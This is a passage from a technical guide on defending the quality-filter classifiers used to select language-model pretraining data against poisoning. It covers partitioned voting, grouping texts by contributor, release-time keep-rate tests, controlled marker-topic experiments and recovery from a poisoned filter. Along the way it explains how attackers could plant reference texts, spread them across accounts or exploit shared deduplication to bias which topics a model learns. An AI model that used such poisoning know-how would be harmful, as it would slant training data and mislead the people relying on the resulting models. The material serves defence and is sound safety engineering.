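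This is a mathematical guarantee, so it holds no matter what the attackers write or how well they know the system. It applies to each page separately, and pages near the cutoff will often have close votes. A team should therefore count the pages decided by a vote of at least 16 to 5, both in its whole crawl and in each sensitive topic.

The guarantee doesn't cover filter evasion, which needs no poisoned examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) similarly argues that voting protects against backdoors only if the attacker can't succeed by changing the input alone.

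Levine and Feizi tested the method on images. With 60,000 handwritten digits split into 1,200 groups, a single classifier was right 77 percent of the time and the vote was right 96 percent of the time. For at least half of the test images, adding or removing up to 448 training images could not change the result. Small colour photographs were much harder. With 50,000 of them in 50 groups, the vote was right 70 percent of the time, and the guarantee for half of the test images covered only nine changes. Using 250 groups lowered these figures to 56 percent and five changes, because each classifier had too few photographs to learn from.

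### What to keep together in a group

How the texts are grouped matters more than the number of classifiers. If the team assigns each text to a group separately and an attacker has planted 200 texts, each group receives nine or ten of them on average, and the chance that any group receives none is about 0.1 percent. Each group has about the same contamination rate as the whole corpus, 0.1 percent, so all 21 classifiers may shift in the same direction. Guaranteed protection against 200 separately assigned texts would require at least 401 classifiers that all agreed, each trained on about 500 positives.

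If those 200 texts come from five accounts, grouping by contributor confines them to five groups. The classifiers trained on those groups may be affected more, since the contamination rate there rises to about 0.4 percent, but the other 16 are untouched. Someone who writes a large part of a source, like the teenager on Scots Wikipedia, also gets only one vote.

The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds accounts. If the attacker submits 200 texts from 40 accounts, random assignment puts at least one malicious account in about 18 of the 21 groups. Limits on texts per account can make this worse by encouraging attackers to use more accounts, so a team that uses both controls also needs a way to find linked accounts.

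Grouping by contributor suits forum answers and package documentation, which usually have one author. Wikipedia articles are harder to group, because even if the team assigns each article to its main author, an attacker who edits 200 articles by other people can still reach every group. Choosing revisions carefully protects better against such edits. Grouping by author also won't limit the effect of coordinated voting on Reddit, which can promote answers by many innocent authors. The natural unit is the registered domain for pages that Wikipedia cites, and it may be the original dataset for a merged instruction collection.

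### What the voting costs

Each of the 21 classifiers learns from about 9,500 positive examples instead of 200,000. Nobody seems to have measured how much this reduction would hurt a pretraining filter. Nait Saada and colleagues obtained a useful filter from only 2,250 science questions, but their classifier had only 385 parameters. A fastText classifier that learns a vector for every word pair probably needs more examples.

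*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to prefer a classifier that learns from little data. If its conjecture is true, partitioned voting with the most data-efficient learning method comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) tries to get more from each example by training several classifiers on it, in a planned pattern that still limits the example's effect on the vote.

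Scoring also takes more computation. *MiniCPM4* estimates that fastText can process 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 processors. Running 21 such classifiers would take up to 21,000 server-hours, though a team can spread the work over many machines. The team can also stop scoring a page once 11 classifiers agree, but then it won't know the safe number. Embedding classifiers can share most of the computation if they use the same fixed embedding model, since only the small final classifier differs.

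The guarantee doesn't cover anything the classifiers share. In this example they all use the same 200,000 negatives, which the calculation assumes are clean. Sharing them gives each classifier more examples of rare topics. A topic that makes up 0.01 percent of the crawl has about 20 pages among 200,000 random negatives but only about one among 9,500. The team could instead divide the negatives by website, but then five malicious contributors and five malicious sites could corrupt ten groups.

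Shared preparation steps can cause the same problem. If the team removes duplicates after merging all the sources, an attacker might copy an innocent text so that the program deletes the original from another group. Each classifier also needs its own cutoff, which the team can set by scoring the same large crawl sample with each one. If the team instead adjusts the number of votes required so that the filter keeps exactly 10 percent of pages, corrupted votes on some pages can change the outcome for others.

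Training must also give the same result each time it runs on the same data, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed. fastText normally trains on several processor threads, which can make repeated runs differ slightly. A team that wants the full guarantee should use one thread.

Pipelines that need a score to decide how many copies of a page to include can convert each classifier's scores to percentiles and take the median of the 21 values. If five classifiers are corrupt, the median still stays between the sixth-lowest and sixth-highest of the values the 21 classifiers would have given without the corruption.

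### Other ways to limit the damage

A simpler form of voting trains one classifier on each of a few reference corpora from different sources. If three classifiers vote, an attacker who poisons one corpus can't change a decision on which all three would otherwise agree. But the corpora have to be independent, because three collections that all include ELI5 would share any poison in it.

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses three classifiers but takes the highest result instead of the median. It sorts pages into 20 levels by each classifier's score, from 0 to 19, so a page at levels 3, 4 and 19 counts as a 19 rather than a 4. Poisoning any one classifier is therefore enough to give a page a high level. A high level also exempts the page from the rule-based filters and makes it a candidate for rewriting into synthetic training text.

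The developers chose the rule to improve both the quality and the quantity of the selected text, and it did both. Each classifier alone labelled 9 to 14 percent of the tokens as high quality, while the combination labelled 25 percent. The model trained on the combined selection also had the best average benchmark score, 59.4, against 58.0 to 58.4 for models trained on the three classifiers' separate selections.

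Requiring agreement would have discarded about 90 percent of the pages that either classifier rated high quality when Su and colleagues compared DCLM's classifier with FineWeb-Edu's on one crawl. Both gave that rating to only 10.1 percent of those pages. These two classifiers reflect quite different ideas of quality, so classifiers trained on random parts of one corpus should agree far more often. For independent corpora, requiring two votes out of three would be a reasonable compromise, but each team would have to measure how much text the rule discards.

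Another approach removes or discounts reference texts that make the classifier worse on a trusted test set. Reject On Negative Impact, the spam-filter defence, was an early version of this in security. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn a weight for every training example by calculating how a small change in that weight would affect performance on a trusted set. They applied this to reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The learned weights cut the loss on held-out science and technology questions by 15 percent. The method is mainly meant to improve training data, although some experiments use 10,000 examples that a chatbot-comparison site had flagged as coming from bots or adversaries.

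None of this helps unless the trusted set includes pages on the attacked topic. If a topic makes up 0.01 percent of the crawl, a random set of 3,000 pages would contain on average 0.3 pages on it, so removing the poisoned texts would usually make no measurable difference on that set. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* suggests using a diverse, carefully annotated validation set, and warns that the defender has to know which groups an attacker might choose. For a quality filter, the team could label 200 pages on each of its most sensitive topics.

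Defences that need no trusted set gave mixed results in the same paper. The researchers attacked a face classifier and tried two methods that remove suspicious training images. Without a defence, the attack cut accuracy on one group of faces by 48 percentage points, and a method called TRIM eliminated that loss. On another group, accuracy fell by 24 points without a defence and by 26 with TRIM.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports much better detection for datasets of captioned images. Its security tool removed 98.4 percent of the poisoned examples on average, but it also removed 5.4 percent of the clean ones and failed against some attackers who knew how it worked. A text tool with the same error rates would delete about 11,000 of 200,000 reference texts to catch 197 of the 200 bad ones. Those error rates might be acceptable for a list of texts to review, but not for automatic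 deletion.

GPT-3's random acceptance of some low-scoring pages helped keep the selected text varied. It was not a security measure, but it does limit suppression. According to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, the GPT-3 developers discarded about 98.7 percent of their data. At that rate, a topic whose pages all scored zero, each with a 1 in 512 chance of getting in, would still have kept roughly 15 percent of its normal share. Random acceptance does little against promotion, as the earlier estimate for this filter showed.

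*MiniCPM4* checks candidate reference texts, which it calls seed data, by training a model on them. It starts with a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and trains it on another 10 billion, 30 percent from the candidate data and the rest from the usual mixture. If the model improves more than it does on the usual mixture alone, the candidates can become positive examples for the classifier. The check takes 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. *MiniCPM4* applies the same check to the text that the finished classifier selects.

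This test measures quality and is poorly suited to catching 200 bad texts in 200,000. If those texts are of average length, they supply about 3 million of the 10 billion training tokens, which is too few to affect a general benchmark. Fluent, factual texts about a supplement might slightly improve the model while still biasing the classifier.

### Why overall scores can miss the problem

A change in one narrow topic hardly affects overall accuracy, and *Data Filtering Networks* showed that accuracy can be a poor guide even when the damage is broad.

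*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* shows, in an experiment with film reviews, that accuracy on one group can fall sharply while the average hardly changes. The researchers trained a neural network on 12,500 reviews to tell favourable ones from unfavourable ones. For each cluster of similar reviews they targeted, they added about twice as many mislabelled reviews as the cluster contained, typically fewer than 300. Accuracy fell by an average of 30 percentage points on the five worst-affected clusters, but by at most 1 point on other reviews. The contamination rate was about 2 percent, far higher than in the supplement example, so these numbers don't predict what would happen to a web filter.

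Language model benchmarks are even less likely to reveal this kind of poisoning. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and at 38 percent accuracy the sampling error is about 0.4 points, or nearly 60 answers. If an attacker raised a topic's share of the training text from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, few or none of the questions would concern that topic, and the added text would displace only a little from each of the other subjects.

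A filter can also treat groups unequally without an attack. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter and used it to score articles from US school newspapers. The rebuilt filter distinguished reference text from crawl text with 91.7 percent accuracy, and it tended to give higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas. A gap between two groups therefore doesn't prove that somebody poisoned the reference corpus. A sudden change between two versions of a filter is more informative.

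### A test before each release

The team should keep a fixed sample of crawl pages, taken after the earlier rules have run but before the quality filter, and label each page by topic, site and language. Before releasing a new classifier, it should score the sample with the old version, the new version, and extra versions each trained without one source of positive examples. It should then compare the share of pages that each version keeps for every topic, site and language. fastText trains quickly enough for this to be practical even with a merged collection of 15 parts.

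Suppose, with invented figures, that the old version of the classifier kept 9 percent of pages on an ingredient and the new one keeps 25 percent. The rate stays at 24 percent when the team leaves out Wikipedia but drops to 10 percent when it leaves out the forum answers. The team would then inspect the forum answers, although even a large difference could have an innocent cause, such as a source that happens to cover the subject well.

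If an attacker has poisoned two sources, leaving out only one may change very little, so the team should also train a classifier on each source alone. With partitioned voting, the 21 classifiers provide similar evidence without extra training. If five of them accept nearly every page on a topic and the other 16 reject most of them, the team can start by examining the contributors in those five groups.

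Each group needs enough pages for a useful comparison. With 1,000 pages and a keep rate of 10 percent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 2 percentage points. If a topic makes up 0.01 percent of the crawl, a random sample would need 10 million pages to include 1,000 on that topic, so the team should search the crawl for pages on its most sensitive topics. It should also retrain the classifier several times, leaving out random texts, to learn how much keep rates normally vary. Otherwise, with thousands of topics to compare, it will waste time investigating differences that are due to chance.

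If keep rates jump for a group of sites that look unrelated, their pages probably share wording, and texts with the same wording may have been added to the reference corpus. Comparing languages matters most when a classifier is trained on several of them together.

The most important pages to check are those that only the new version accepts. Suppose each version keeps a billion pages, and 50 million of the new version's pages are ones the old version rejected. If a million of the new version's pages are about a promoted topic, they make up 0.1 percent of everything it keeps but could be 2 percent of the newly accepted pages. Clustering the newly accepted pages by meaning should make the topic much easier to see, even if nobody had put it on a list.

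Reading a few pages from each version is a weaker check. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, asked two machine learning researchers to say whether passages came from C4 or FineWeb, two datasets built from the same archive with similar rules. They were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for a small neural classifier. Removing line breaks, lists and other formatting lowered the classifier's accuracy to 72 percent, so it had relied partly on layout.

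A team can use the same method by training a classifier to separate pages that only the old filter accepts from pages that only the new one accepts, then looking at the words and formats that distinguish the two groups. This may reveal a change in style that a comparison by topic would miss. Any deliberate change to the filter will leave some pattern, however, so the classifier's ability to separate the pages isn't evidence of an attack.

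### A controlled test with a marker topic

The release test shows whether keep rates have changed, but not how many bad examples it would take to change them. To measure that, the team can add pages on a harmless marker topic, such as the restoration of canal locks, to a copy of its reference corpus. It should use genuine pages already in the crawl, and measure keep rates on different pages about the same topic.

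The table gives suitable steps for a marker with a crawl share of 0.01 percent, a clean density ratio of 0.1, and 200,000 positives. The last column shows the worst-case ratio, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Contamination rate | Marker texts among the positives | Worst-case density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 20 | 1.1 |
| 0.03 percent | 60 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 200 | 10.1 |
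| 0.3 percent | 600 | 30.1 |
| 1 percent | 2,000 | 100.1 |

The team trains a classifier at each step and plots the marker's keep rate. If the rate barely moves at 200 texts, the worst-case estimate was far too pessimistic for this classifier. If it doubles at 20, the team should tighten its controls on contributors first. The team also adds the same number of random crawl pages to another copy of the corpus, to see how much of the change comes from replacing good examples alone.

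One marker isn't enough. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that attackers could affect some groups significantly more easily than others, even within one standard dataset. A sensible set would include a topic the reference corpus rarely covers, one it covers well, and a writing style that appears across many subjects. A harmless dispute, such as whether milk should go into the cup before the tea, would test whether the classifier can favour one side.

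The same test can check partitioned voting. The team assigns 200 marker texts to five invented contributors, then repeats the test with the same texts spread across 200. The marker texts should affect the vote much less in the first case. If they don't, the team should look for something the classifiers share.

The contaminated texts must stay in a separate test environment. Nobody should post them online, add them to a public source, or use classifiers trained on them to filter a dataset. Before each release, the team can compare the hashes of its production corpus and classifier with those from the test to make sure that no contaminated texts or test classifiers have entered production by mistake.

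A group that ran this test and published the curves would help other teams even if poisoned examples had little effect on its own classifier.

### Recovering from a poisoned filter

When a test shows a suspicious shift, the team should first stop using the classifier for new datasets and save everything as it stands. It can then narrow the cause by leaving out one source, then one part of that source, then groups of contributors. Ranking the reference texts by how much wording they share with the newly accepted pages should shorten the search. The *TraceGuard* paper cites work on poison forensics, which traces an attack through the effect of training examples on a model's parameters.

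To confirm the cause, the team removes the suspected texts, retrains, and checks whether the topic's keep rate returns to normal. For comparison, it should also retrain with the same number of other texts removed at random instead, because any deletion changes the classifier a little. If the suspected texts are responsible, the team should also check other texts from the same contributors and negative examples from the same sites. A record of each text's origin makes this quick, but without one, the safest choice may be to drop the whole source.

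The team then scores the crawl again with the repaired classifier. This removes pages that the poisoned filter wrongly accepted. It can also restore the pages they displaced, but only if the team kept the rejected pages or can download the same crawl again. Anyone else who uses the classifier or its dataset should get a list of the affected pages. If the poisoned filter's selections were used to train a later classifier or as seeds for synthetic text, that classifier or text needs rebuilding too.

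It is harder to decide what to do with models that have already trained on the affected data. Mansour and Heckel found that text generated by a model carries recognisable traces of the filtered dataset it learned from, so a filter's bias can survive training. They also estimated the mixture of sources in a model's training data by classifying random text that the model generated. A team could look for a promoted topic in the same way, but a topic that makes up 0.1 percent of the training text might appear in only 100 of 100,000 generated passages.

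A direct comparison would be more informative. The team can take a nearly finished model, continue training one copy on the affected data and another on the corrected data, and ask both the same questions about the topic. Judging by the short training run in *MiniCPM4*, this could take a few hundred GPU hours at the 1-billion-parameter scale. The questions should test whether the model recommends a product, repeats a false claim or leaves out one side of a dispute, since a general benchmark would miss these.

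If the two copies give similar answers and the extra pages were genuine and varied, correcting the data for the next model is probably enough. If the answers differ on something like a medical treatment, the team should test the released model on the same questions. The team could then train that model further on balanced text and test it again, or restrict its use for that subject in the meantime. Retraining from scratch would make sense only if the slant were serious and remained after the further training.
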